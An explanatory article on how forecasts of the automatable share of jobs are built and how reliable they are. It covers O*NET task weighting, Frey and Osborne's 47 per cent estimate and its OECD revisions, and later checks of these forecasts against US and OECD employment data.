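# How reliable are forecasts of the share of a job that AI can automate?

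## What a forecast of an automatable share measures

Since the early 2010s, economists, consultancies, international bodies and AI companies have published estimates of how much of people's work computers could take over, nearly always as a percentage. The best known, from 2013, put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of computerisation. In November 2025, McKinsey estimated in *Agents, robots, and us* that existing technology could in theory automate more than half of US working hours. That same month, MIT researchers linked current AI to 11.7 per cent of the value of US wages.

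The three figures are percentages of different things (jobs, hours and wages), so they are not rival forecasts of lost jobs. McKinsey warns that its own number "is not a forecast of job losses". Governments and newspapers still use such figures to judge which jobs are at risk, so it matters what goes into them.

### A job as a list of tasks

Nearly every recent estimate starts by breaking a job into tasks, such as "write and test code". The reasoning is that a new tool seldom takes over a whole occupation at once, but it does change how long particular tasks take. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to David Autor and co-authors, who found in 2003 that American work had shifted away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998. The shift happened overwhelmingly within occupations, so counting job titles would have missed most of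 it.

The lists come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each occupation has a code (software developers are 15-1252.00), a description, the skills and abilities the work requires, and a set of one-sentence task statements. Software developers have 17 statements, which vary in how much of the job they cover. One is "Develop or direct software system testing or validation procedures, programming, or documentation", which covers much of what outsiders think of as the job. Two others are nearly identical and describe supervising programmers and other technical staff. If every statement counted equally, supervision would make up 12 per cent of a developer's job, and testing, programming and documentation together would make up 6 per cent.

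*Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks across 923 occupations in the O*NET database. Surveyed workers report whether each task is relevant to their job, how often they do it, and how important it is on a scale of one to five. O*NET's *Task Statements* defines a task as "core" if at least 67 per cent of these workers call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3.0. Other tasks are "supplemental".

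O*NET's *Task Ratings*, the file of workers' survey answers, records each task's importance, relevance and frequency but not how long it takes, so researchers have to estimate the time themselves.

The task lists also go out of date. According to O*NET's *What's New*, the August 2026 release included new task ratings for 205 of roughly 900 occupations. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that the lists omit know-how that nobody can fully write down, relationships, and the way one task feeds into the next. The OpenAI-led team that produced the most widely used task ratings, from 2023, conceded that its analysis would be largely invalid if people don't work in separable tasks.

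### From scores to a share

To get from the list to a percentage, a researcher gives each task a score between 0 and 1 for what AI can do with it, and a weight for how much of the job it makes up. Multiplying and adding gives the share:

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of task $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $S$ is the figure for the whole occupation. The score and the weight can each be defined in several ways.

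A hypothetical software developer works 40 hours a week: 10 writing code, 4 testing, 2 on documentation, 4 reviewing colleagues' code, 12 on requirements and meetings, and 8 on operations (keeping live systems running). Suppose that AI halves the time the developer needs for coding, testing, documentation and code review. It could also do the testing and documentation with no person involved, but it can't help with requirements, meetings or operations.

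| What the figure counts | Weight on each task | Score for each task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks touched | 1/6 | 1 if AI halves the time | 4/6 = 67% |
| Time touched | hours / 40 | 1 if AI halves the time | 20/40 = 50% |
| Time saved | hours / 40 | fraction of the time saved | 10/40 = 25% |
| Time fully automated | hours / 40 | 1 if AI can do it unaided | 6/40 = 15% |

Every row describes the same developer and the same AI. The 67, 50 and 25 per cent figures are all based on a person still doing the work with AI's help, and only the 15 per cent figure is for work AI could do by itself. Other figures are possible. An employer who handed testing and documentation entirely to AI, and kept it as an assistant for coding and review, would save 13 hours, or about 33 per cent.

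The forecast also depends on how finely the job is divided into tasks. The official task statement merges coding, testing and documentation into one line, which leaves the developer with four tasks. AI touches two of them, so the share is 50 per cent instead of 67. The effect is worse if a rater has to give that merged line a single yes or no for "AI can do this alone", because the 15 per cent then becomes either 40 or zero.

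Tasks can also get partial credit. In the 2023 ratings, a task gets half credit if AI could halve the time it takes, but only with software beyond the chatbot. If code review were such a task, the developer's "time touched" would drop from 50 to 45 per cent. Mouchel and colleagues tried different values for this credit and found that their own index counts more exposed workers than the 2023 index at some values and fewer at others. They regard the value as a choice that no data can settle, and they caution that the weighted sum is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate.

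Researchers also disagree about how to weight tasks, though some of the disagreement has little effect on the results. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) raises 2 to the power of a task's importance rating and multiplies by its relevance, so a task rated 5 counts sixteen times as much as an equally relevant task rated 1. This is based on the researchers' intuition that a five-point scale compresses a very wide range. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026), which scores tasks by how well AI could learn them through trial-and-error training, uses the importance ratings unchanged. Its weighted and unweighted occupation scores correlate at 0.9995, so the weights hardly matter there.

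Weighting tasks by time can greatly change the share of a job that counts as exposed to AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the hours spent on each task by multiplying how often workers do it by how long it takes. To estimate durations, they had a language model compare tasks in pairs and judge which takes longer, then solved for durations that fit the ranking and fill a seven-hour day. Massage therapists had 44 per cent of their tasks exposed but only 16 per cent of their time, because the exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take relatively little time. For forest and conservation workers, the exposed share fell from 29 per cent to about 4, while for actuaries it rose from 37 to 89 per cent. Weighting by time also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of those 11 were clerical or customer-service jobs, and computer programmers were among the replacements.

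These hours are estimates too. The team asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including software development, to rank their own tasks by duration. The rankings matched the computed ones moderately well (rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement), about as closely as a typical worker agreed with the rest of the group. This is good evidence that counting tasks misleads, but weaker evidence that the right number for actuaries is 89.

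### Five claims behind one percentage

Suppose everyone agreed on the list, the weights and the scores. A sentence such as "AI can automate 30 per cent of this job" could still mean any of these:

1. AI could help a person do the tasks faster.
2. AI could do the tasks alone.
3. People use AI for the tasks at work.
4. Using AI for the tasks saves the employer money.
5. Employment in the occupation falls.

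Most published figures support only the claim that AI could help. Economists call this exposure, meaning the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, notes that some researchers use the term to mean a risk of automation, others a chance to assist workers, and others any potential for change, while policymakers treat these meanings as interchangeable.

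AI may be able to help with a task without anyone using it for that task. The 2023 ratings mark authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, and Anthropic (2026) thinks the rating is probably right, but the company had not seen people use its model Claude for this. Laws, software requirements and the need for a human check can all prevent use. A lack of recorded use is also weak evidence that AI can't help, since a lawyer may rely on a specialised legal product that doesn't appear in a chatbot company's logs.

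Using AI doesn't necessarily save money either. The median American software developer earned $63.98 an hour in 2024, so the ten hours saved in the hypothetical week are worth about $640. The employer saves money only if buying, setting up and supervising the AI costs less than that. Exposure scores include no wages or prices, as the ILO brief stresses, so they can't show whether it does.

Cheaper work can bring in more customers, so converting a share of tasks into a number of jobs requires assumptions that no exposure score contains. Jobs can also disappear without being automated. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work because offices stopped using typewriters.

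Press coverage of the MIT figure confused technical overlap with cost-competitiveness and with replacing workers. In *MIT report*, Smith (2025) covered the figure for *Fortune* under a headline saying that AI "can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". In MIT's *The Iceberg Index*, a set of answers to common questions, the researchers explain that a score of 12 per cent means AI overlaps with skills that account for 12 per cent of an occupation's wage value, "not 12% of jobs". Smith also wrote that the research concerns work AI can do at a competitive cost, but the researchers say that their index leaves out economic incentives. Smith does add further down that the figure is not a prediction of vanishing jobs.

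### Two tests of reliability

There are two ways to independently check an estimate of a job's automatable share. One is to see whether different methods give similar results for the same occupations. The other is to see whether the estimates predicted what happened later.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence on its own, because they can have the same errors. Almost all of them use the same American task lists, and some also depend on another method's ratings. For example, Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, built from logs of what people do with Claude, gives a task zero if the 2023 ratings classed it as not exposed, however often people use Claude for it. Mouchel and colleagues point out that this measure is therefore not independent of the 2023 ratings.

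Measures of AI exposure disagree widely. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) reports that three AI models, given the same instructions and tasks, produced average exposure scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. Yin's summary for general readers, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor), puts the share of occupations that count as highly exposed at between 14 and 51 per cent, depending on the model. Older and newer scores also rank different workers as most exposed. The ILO brief compares seven measures and finds that the 2013 scores behind the 47 per cent figure are negatively correlated with wages (−0.56), so low-paid jobs look most at risk. A 2018 measure of AI exposure is positively correlated with wages (0.54). Part of that gap is legitimate because the two measures cover different technologies, but a worker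 reading either would be unlikely to know that.

Predicting outcomes is a harder test for a score than agreeing with other scores, and the outcome has to match the claim being made. A score for whether AI could help with a task should be checked against what AI can later do. It should be checked against jobs only if someone reads it as a job forecast. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) applied both tests to measures published between 2003 and 2019. On average, one measure explained 11 per cent of the variation in another across occupations. In unemployment-benefit records from the US states for 2010 to 2020, the best single measure explained 10.7 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk, and the 2013 scores explained 0.1 per cent.

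Combining all the measures explained far more of the variation, 29.1 per cent. Adding them to a model that already included each occupation's education and skills, the state and the season raised the variation explained from 57.9 to 76.2 per cent. The gain is real, but the weights on the measures were fitted to the unemployment data, and the held-out records used to check the model came from the same decade, so nobody could have made this forecast in 2010.

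To separate AI's effect from other economic changes, researchers mostly rely on difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups' outcomes changed over the same period. If employment fell by 2 per cent in highly exposed occupations and rose by 3 per cent in barely exposed ones, the estimated effect is a loss of 5 percentage points. The method works only if both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount without AI, and a downturn that hit office work hardest would produce the same gap. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, warns that most studies linking exposure to employment can't rule out such causes.

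Researchers use exposure scores to group occupations, so disagreement between scores carries over into the employment results. When Yin and colleagues changed the AI model that did the rating, the estimated effect on individual workers varied by a factor of 2.4, and a county-level estimate went from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. Usage logs have the same weakness. In *Who Uses AI*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform whose logs they used, which moved the estimated employment effect by a factor of 1.9. Logs from the consumer and business versions of a single company's product gave effects of opposite sign. A finding that exposed occupations are losing jobs is therefore much more convincing if it holds with scores from another source.

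## Judging whole occupations: the 47 per cent estimate and its revisions

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne reached the 47 per cent estimate by judging whole occupations rather than adding up tasks. They asked whether computers could do all the work in each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, which made up about 97 per cent of American employment in 2010. The 47 per cent is therefore the share of workers whose occupation scored above a cut-off, not the share of any job that can be automated.

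### From 70 judgements to 702 scores

The 70 judgements drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne read each occupation's O*NET description and tasks and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could perform the tasks, assuming plenty of data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task, simplified if necessary, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. Thirty-seven got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers and loan officers, and 33 got a 0, including surgeons, lawyers and waiters.

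To extend the labels, the researchers needed something measurable that all 702 occupations share. They argued that three kinds of work still defeated machines, and they called these "bottlenecks". They chose nine O*NET ratings to represent them:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of fine arts.
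- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Most of the ratings give the level of ability a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

Picture each occupation as a point whose position depends on its nine ratings, so that occupations with similar demands lie close together. Seventy of the points carry a label. The model, a Gaussian process classifier, estimates a value $f$ for any other point from the labelled points around it, and near neighbours count for more than distant ones. A formula then turns $f$ into a probability:

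$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

An $f$ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an $f$ of 2.75 gives 0.94. An occupation unlike any of the 70 would also get roughly 0.5. Unlike ordinary logistic regression ("logit"), which would give each rating a fixed weight, the Gaussian process lets the effect of one rating depend on the level of another.

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled non-automatable, it ranked them correctly about 89 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for logit. This is good evidence that the labels follow a pattern in the nine ratings, but no evidence that they are right, because the classifier could do just as well if the workshop had made consistent mistakes.

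The last step was to set the cut-offs. Occupations scoring 0.7 or more counted as high risk and held 47 per cent of employment. Those scoring from 0.3 to 0.7 counted as medium risk and held 19 per cent, and those below 0.3 held 33 per cent.

Retail salespersons scored 0.92, which means that, on nine ratings, the job closely resembles occupations the workshop considered fully automatable. It doesn't mean that computers could do 92 per cent of a salesperson's work.

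### How much the labels can bear

The 47 per cent estimate depends on the workshop's 70 labels, some of which are hard to defend. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) singles out accountants and auditors, an occupation the workshop labelled automatable. O*NET listed 17 tasks for it, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials about regulatory matters, supervising audits and developing accounting systems. The label implies that the equipment available in 2013 could do all 17.

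They also object to the assumption that the data would be available. Gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs, and the assumption excludes that work from the judgement of whether a machine could do the job. The workshop labelled 13 non-routine cognitive occupations automatable, and O*NET rates the importance of information-gathering as average or above in 12 of them.

Coelli and Borland suspect that technologists overrate their own technology. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, had already asked much larger groups which of the same 70 occupations were at risk in the next two decades. On average, 101 robotics experts marked 29.0 occupations as at risk, 200 AI experts 31.1, and 473 readers of a news website 36.5. The experts were more cautious than the public, and the workshop's count of 37 was close to the public's average.

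The disagreement among experts in the same field is more telling. The number of occupations they marked had a standard deviation of about ten in both expert groups, so a different few specialists could have produced a very different training set. Walsh also found that people who expected human-level AI later tended to mark fewer occupations, so their answers partly reflected their general view of AI's pace as well as their knowledge of the jobs.

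A yes-or-no label hides disagreement among experts. In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) asked 35 Austrian machine-learning and industry experts a looser question, whether technology would replace the characteristic tasks of an occupation "to a significant degree" within ten years. For accountants 63 per cent said yes, for software developers 36 per cent and for waiters 18 per cent. Even by this looser standard, more than a third of the experts wouldn't have labelled accountants automatable.

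At the 0.7 cut-off, the classifier also put nine of the 70 labelled occupations on the opposite side from their label. The workshop had labelled waiters as not automatable, but they scored 0.94, so the 47 per cent includes them. Surveyors were labelled automatable but scored 0.38. Frey and Osborne treat the labels as noisy and such changes as likely corrections. Some may be, but the method provides no way to tell a correction from a new error.

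Scores for single occupations are even less reliable. None of the 70 labelled occupations was a software job, for example, so the model extrapolated its software scores entirely from other kinds of work. It gave application developers 0.042 and computer programmers 0.48, although Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016) point out in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* that the two jobs have many related tasks. The low score for developers also conflicts with Frey and Osborne's statement in their own paper that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable".

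Brandes and Wattenhofer checked whether the scores were consistent with one another. They split each occupation's score among its tasks, requiring related tasks in different occupations to have similar values, and then predicted each occupation's score from the tasks of all the others. More than half of the predictions came within 20 percentage points of the original scores, but some were very different. Compensation and benefits managers fell from 96 per cent to 9, while supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6 per cent to 83. The predictions derive from the original scores, so they can't show which figure is correct, but they show that similar work got very different scores.

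### Dexterity that raises the risk

Coelli and Borland found that across 698 occupations, all three perception and manipulation ratings rise with predicted automation, manual dexterity most steeply. If dexterity stopped machines, jobs that demand more of it would have lower automation scores, but watch repairers and people who sew by hand both score 0.99.

The likely reason is that jobs full of handwork seldom require much negotiation or originality, and low ratings on those push the score up. The simple correlation therefore slightly overstates the problem. When Coelli and Borland put all nine ratings into a single logit model of the 70 labels, manual dexterity and cramped work made an automatable label less likely, as the theory requires. Finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely, although a bottleneck should make it less likely. None of these effects is firm, because there are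 only 70 occupations and the ratings overlap heavily.

A single bottleneck should be enough to protect a job. If machines can't handle small parts, a watch repairer should stay in work even if the job involves little negotiating. Coelli and Borland couldn't tell whether the classifier is flexible enough to represent this, but the 0.99 it gave watch repairers suggests that in practice it didn't.

### Moving the cut-off

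Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share at a range of cut-offs, using the published scores and scores from two logit models of their own. Their employment data leave out the self-employed, which is probably why the 0.7 row begins with 48 per cent instead of 47.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's scores | Linear logit | Non-linear logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% | 58% | 57% |
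| 0.70 | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 31% | 47% |

Nothing in the data favours a cut-off of 0.7 over 0.6 or 0.8. Light truck drivers, whom workshop participants had labelled fully automatable, scored 0.69 and so fell outside the high-risk group. At a cut-off of 0.7, the choice of model matters less than the choice of cut-off, but at 0.95 changing the model moves the estimate from 17 to 47 per cent.

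The scores also bunch near 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne interpreted the gap in the middle as a forecast that a first wave of automation would be followed by a "technological plateau" while engineers work on the remaining bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland think it is far more likely that the method produced the gap. Fitting this type of model to yes-or-no labels that are split almost evenly tends to push predictions towards 0 and 1, regardless of how automation will actually proceed.

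### The worker-level revisions: 9 and 14 per cent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that people with the same job title do different tasks, so an occupation that looks automatable may include plenty of work that isn't. They therefore estimated the risk for individual workers instead of whole occupations. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey that asks adults how often they do things at work such as advising people, writing reports or using spreadsheets. They related American workers' answers to the 2013 scores of their occupations, and used that relationship to estimate each worker's probability of automation. Only 9 per cent of American workers had a probability above 70 per cent. The average share across 21 OECD countries was also 9 per cent, with national figures from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

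Worker-level data account for only part of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, reported that the American figure drops from 38 to 9 per cent when only the treatment of tasks changes. The other nine points must therefore come from some other difference between the studies. *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, from the German think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, explains the drop from 38 to 9 per cent by specialisation, with workers in the same occupation settling into different niches that are hard to automate.

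Coelli and Borland doubt that varied work within occupations explains most of the difference between the estimates. They attribute most of it to blurring in the PIAAC data, which sort workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and cover a fixed set of tasks. For example, one group might contain two equally large occupations, with scores of 0.95 and 0.25. If the occupations are judged separately, half of the workers are at high risk. If the data don't distinguish them, every worker scores close to the average of 0.60, and the high-risk share falls to zero although no one's work has changed.

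The statistical model can have a similar effect. Stephany and Lorenz combined their Austrian experts' answers with PIAAC data on individual workers. With yes-or-no labels, the predictions split into a high group and a low group, with many workers at high risk. With the fraction of experts who said yes, which they say the 9 per cent study in effect used, the predictions gathered in the middle and few workers passed the 70 per cent cut-off. For accountants, 63 per cent of the experts said yes, which a majority vote turns into a 1, while the fraction stays at 0.63, already under the cut-off. The ranking of broad occupation groups hardly changed between the two versions.

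The two versions are not perfectly comparable, because the yes-or-no version used a smaller sample, limited to occupations on which at least 75 per cent of the experts agreed. But both included workers' individual tasks, and only one produced a small high-risk group. Allowing for varied work within occupations is therefore not enough by itself to explain a figure as low as 9 per cent.

A second OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), covered 32 countries and used finer occupational categories. It returned to the bottlenecks to automation identified in 2013. According to a presentation by Quintini (2019), they began with the Canadian part of PIAAC, which records occupations in enough detail to match the original labels, and then extended the results to other countries. They estimated that 14 per cent of jobs, equivalent to more than 66 million workers,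 had a risk of automation above 70 per cent, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

The countries differ from those in the 9 per cent average, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, if coarse categories explained nearly all of the fall from 47 per cent, finer ones should have raised the estimate much more. Some of the drop probably reflects real differences between workers' jobs.

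The revised figure depends on the cut-off as much as the original does. Nedelkoska and Quintini put another 32 per cent of jobs between 50 and 70 per cent risk, so a cut-off of 50 per cent would raise their high-risk share to 46 per cent, close to the original 47 per cent.

Later OECD work moved away from counting jobs at risk. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022) found that even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27 per cent of the required skills and abilities are highly automatable. Because this range is a share of what a job requires, it is closer to the automatable share of a job than the 47 or 9 per cent estimates are. The finding also conflicts with the workshop's premise that machines could take over all the tasks of 37 occupations.

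### Susceptibility or forecast?

Frey and Osborne measure only what technology could do, "over some unspecified number of years", and make "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They say they left out factors including wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also say their scores ignore cases in which automating some tasks frees workers for others. Coelli and Borland accept that this was the aim and don't fault the scores for failing to match total employment.

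The dates in the same paper weaken the defence. In their conclusions, Frey and Osborne define jobs at risk as those that could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". They suggest the probabilities can serve as "a rough timeline", with the highest-scoring occupations being automated first. They also write that most transport workers and the bulk of office support workers are "likely to be substituted by computer capital" in the first wave. These claims go beyond what machines could do in principle, so newspapers and governments had good reason to treat them as a forecast.

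The method can't predict when jobs will disappear. The workshop's question concerned existing equipment and mentioned no date, and a score measures how closely an occupation resembles the ones labelled 1. A job scored 0.95 therefore won't necessarily disappear earlier than one scored 0.75.

Without the dates, though, the claim is very hard to test. Frey and Osborne concede that nobody can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable until someone has computerised it, so an occupation that still employed many people in 2050 wouldn't prove them wrong. "A decade or two" from 2013 ends between 2023 and 2033, which is specific enough to check against employment records. In an early check covering the years to 2018, Coelli and Borland found that the scores added nothing to an older classification of jobs by how routine they are.

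## What happened to the jobs that earlier forecasts marked as vulnerable

Employment in the occupations that Frey and Osborne classed as high risk rose after their paper appeared. Coelli and Borland put the rise at about 7.4 per cent between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9 per cent for all other US occupations. This rise alone doesn't refute the scores, because a growing population or rising incomes can add jobs faster than automation removes them. Relative growth is a fairer test. Occupations with higher scores usually grew more slowly than the rest, but by a modest margin, and an older, simpler measure predicted the slow growth at least as well.

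### Automation scores against US employment

Coelli and Borland used US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) employment data for 701 occupations to test whether the automation scores explained employment growth, giving larger occupations more weight. With no other variables in the model, an occupation scored 0 grew by an average of 13.0 per cent over the five years and an occupation scored 1 by 6.4 per cent (coefficient −6.59). This relationship is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but the scores account for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations.

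Most of the relationship disappears once the model accounts for routine work. Economists have long sorted jobs by whether the work is routine, meaning that it follows explicit rules, and by whether it is mainly mental or manual. When Coelli and Borland added these categories, the coefficient on the score shrank to −2.69, which is smaller in magnitude than its standard error of 2.85. Routine mental jobs, here mostly office and sales work, grew by about 1 per cent, while the other three categories grew by 11 to 12 per cent. When the analysis starts in 2010, the coefficient is −7.05 without the categories and +1.90 with them, and neither figure is significant at the 5 per cent level.

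Frey and Osborne's risk scores overlap heavily with the routine and non-routine job categories. In 2013, 81 per cent of workers in routine mental jobs were in high-risk occupations, against 12 per cent of those in non-routine mental jobs. The jobs rated high risk were therefore largely the clerical and sales jobs that economists already expected to lag. The scores and categories differed for personal care aides, whose work is manual and non-routine but was rated high risk. The number of aides nearly doubled in five years, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

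Frey and Osborne theorized that work is harder to automate when it requires dexterity or takes place in awkward spaces. This theory matched job growth better than their automation scores did. Coelli and Borland sorted occupations into thirds by these manual demands and found that the lowest third grew 6.3 percentage points less than the middle third, as the theory implies. But the top third grew no faster than the middle, so the results only partly support the theory.

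Atalay (2020) found in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* that the same scores explained 18.5 per cent of the variation in employment growth between 2010 and 2019, compared with 1.0 per cent in Coelli and Borland's analysis of 2010 to 2018. Much of the difference probably arises because Atalay used 100 broad occupations instead of 701 narrow ones. The quirks of single occupations average out in broad groups, and Atalay reports that every measure predicts less well with finer categories. The 18.5 per cent also includes any explanatory power the scores share with measures of routine work, and the two correlate at 0.79 across these groups.

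The scores therefore give some information about differences between broad families of jobs, such as clerical work and health care, but very little about individual occupations. This matters because people often look up their own.

### The same test in other countries

Georgieff and Milanez, in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), ran a similar check for the OECD, covering 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 per cent in jobs at high risk and by 18 per cent in jobs at low risk. The 12-point gap is much wider than the 3.5 points in the American data. One likely reason is that the OECD's method marks far fewer jobs as high risk (14 per cent on average), so the groups being compared are more extreme.

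Total employment nevertheless rose in every country. Employment grew more slowly in high-risk occupations, but an OECD policy brief of the same title adds that it grew faster in countries with a higher automation risk in 2012. Anyone who had used the national risk figures to predict where employment would grow least would therefore have had the order backwards. The slow growth in high-risk occupations did matter for people with little education, who already worked disproportionately in those occupations in 2012 and were even more concentrated there by the end of the period.

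AI-specific scores did worse at predicting employment than scores for automation in general. Georgieff and Hyee (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and employment*, adapted a 2018 index that rates an occupation's exposure to AI by how much it relies on the abilities in which AI has progressed most. Across 23 OECD countries from 2012 to 2019, they found no clear relationship between exposure and employment growth. In occupations with high computer use, higher exposure went with faster employment growth. Where computer use was low, there were signs that higher exposure went with weaker growth in working hours. Because most of the period had passed by the time the index appeared in 2018, the study is closer to fitting past data than to testing a forecast.

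That index also fits more recent data poorly. According to Levanon (2026), it ranks managers, analysts and lawyers among the workers most at risk, but BLS data for 2025 show employment turning down sharply in clerical and sales occupations and growing faster in much of professional and managerial work.

### The occupations that writers named

Handel (2022), in an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, tracked employment from 1999 in 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples of vulnerable jobs, from truck drivers to cashiers. Between 1999 and 2009, combined employment in these occupations grew by 8.5 per cent, more slowly than employment overall (10.5 per cent). Between 2008 and 2018 it grew by 7.5 per cent, slightly faster than employment overall (6.6 per cent). A wave of automation concentrated on these jobs should have lowered their growth relative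 to the average.

Handel compared ten occupations that earlier computers had hardly touched, such as interpreters and fast-food workers, with 17 that ordinary software had been changing for years, such as loan officers and telemarketers. The ten grew by 13.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018. The 17 grew by only 2.7 per cent, and 11 of them shrank, but seven had already been shrinking in the previous decade. Handel found little evidence that job loss had sped up in general. Older technology or offshoring had already weakened most of the occupations that declined.

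Radiologists aren't among the 27, because the BLS doesn't count them separately, but Handel found figures from the American Medical Association. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the outlook for radiology jobs over the next five to ten years quite negative. The number of radiologists treating patients rose from 36,493 that year to 37,068 in 2019, though three years is a short test of his prediction.

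### A check that runs to 2024

The first decade of Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" has now passed. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares Frey and Osborne's risk scores with employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and grew by 8 per cent in low-risk ones. Wages rose in all three groups, with the largest increase (26 per cent) in the high-risk group.

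Low-risk occupations did best, as the scores imply, but the evidence is limited. The comparison covers only 70 occupations, from the top and bottom of Microsoft's ranking of how much its chatbot can help with each job, so they don't represent the 702 that Frey and Osborne scored. The period also includes the pandemic. The averages give each occupation equal weight, so fashion models count as much as customer service representatives, and the number of fashion models rose by 131 per cent. Without fashion models, the high-risk average would be about −6 per cent, the same as the moderate-risk average.

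Outcomes varied far more within each group than the averages differed between groups. Employment fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations, but also in 8 of the 16 low-risk ones. The largest loss (telemarketers, 51 per cent) and the largest gain (models) were both in the high-risk group. Broady and colleagues conclude that the scores describe exposure to technology and shouldn't serve as a linear forecast of decline.

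### Who claimed unemployment benefits

Employment figures can hide job losses, because an occupation can grow while employers replace some of its workers with others who have different skills. Frank and colleagues looked for these losses in US unemployment-benefit records from 2010 to 2020. They calculated an "unemployment risk" for each broad occupation group in each state and month by dividing the number of people receiving benefits by the number either receiving benefits or in work. An occupation's share of state employment correlated only weakly with this risk (−0.13).

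Frey and Osborne's scores explained almost none of the variation in unemployment risk, but they explained 18.5 per cent of the variation in employment growth in Atalay's data. Both results can be true if occupations shrink mainly because employers don't replace people who leave. Handel notes that firms often prefer this to layoffs.

Combining the scores worked much better than using any one of them. In the version of the study published in 2025, adding 12 scores to a model that already included education, skills, state, year and month raised the share of variation it explained by 18.1 percentage points.

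Frank and colleagues tested this gain out of sample using ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the model on nine-tenths of the records, predicts the remaining tenth and repeats the process until every tenth has been predicted. The gain held up. If the tenths are random, however, the model may predict construction workers in Texas in May 2014 after being fitted to data on the same group from April and June. The main text reports no test that fits the model on early years and predicts later ones. Several of the scores also didn't exist until 2018 or later.

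Some evidence suggests that a real forecast would have done worse. A score for how much an occupation uses computers predicted unemployment risk increasingly well until 2016, then less well, and by 2020 the relationship had reversed. A model fitted to the first half of the decade would have based its later predictions on the old relationship.

The weights in the model are also hard to interpret as the effect of automation. Once the other variables are included, Frey and Osborne's probability has a negative weight (−0.314), so a higher risk of automation goes with lower unemployment risk. The 2023 ratings of exposure to language models also have a small negative weight, while exposure to robots has a large positive one. Negative weights are common when predictors overlap, but they mean that a higher exposure score doesn't always raise the ensemble's prediction of unemployment risk.

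Another doubt is that the official classification has only 23 broad groups, so a dozen fixed scores can come fairly close to giving each group its own average. Some of the 18 points may therefore reflect lasting differences in how often, say, builders and teachers claim benefits, for reasons unrelated to AI. Lund and colleagues cite the result as a warning against relying on any single score. It supports that warning well, but it is much weaker evidence that the ensemble could forecast the next decade.

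### The offshoring forecast

A forecast about offshoring has had more time to be tested. In the late 2000s, the economist Alan Blinder ranked US occupations by how easily employers could move the work abroad, and estimated that roughly a quarter of US jobs were potentially offshorable. His method was similar to Frey and Osborne's. He used O*NET descriptions and assumed that work done on site or face to face with customers would stay in the US.

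About ten years later Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at the freelancing platform Upwork, checked what had happened to these jobs. A press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) gives the results. Of 26 occupations that Blinder had called "highly offshorable", 15 had added jobs and 11 had lost them, and the combined loss was under 200,000. The next tier, which Blinder had called "offshorable", had gained more than 1.5 million jobs. The number of data-entry workers fell as expected, but the number of actuaries kept growing.

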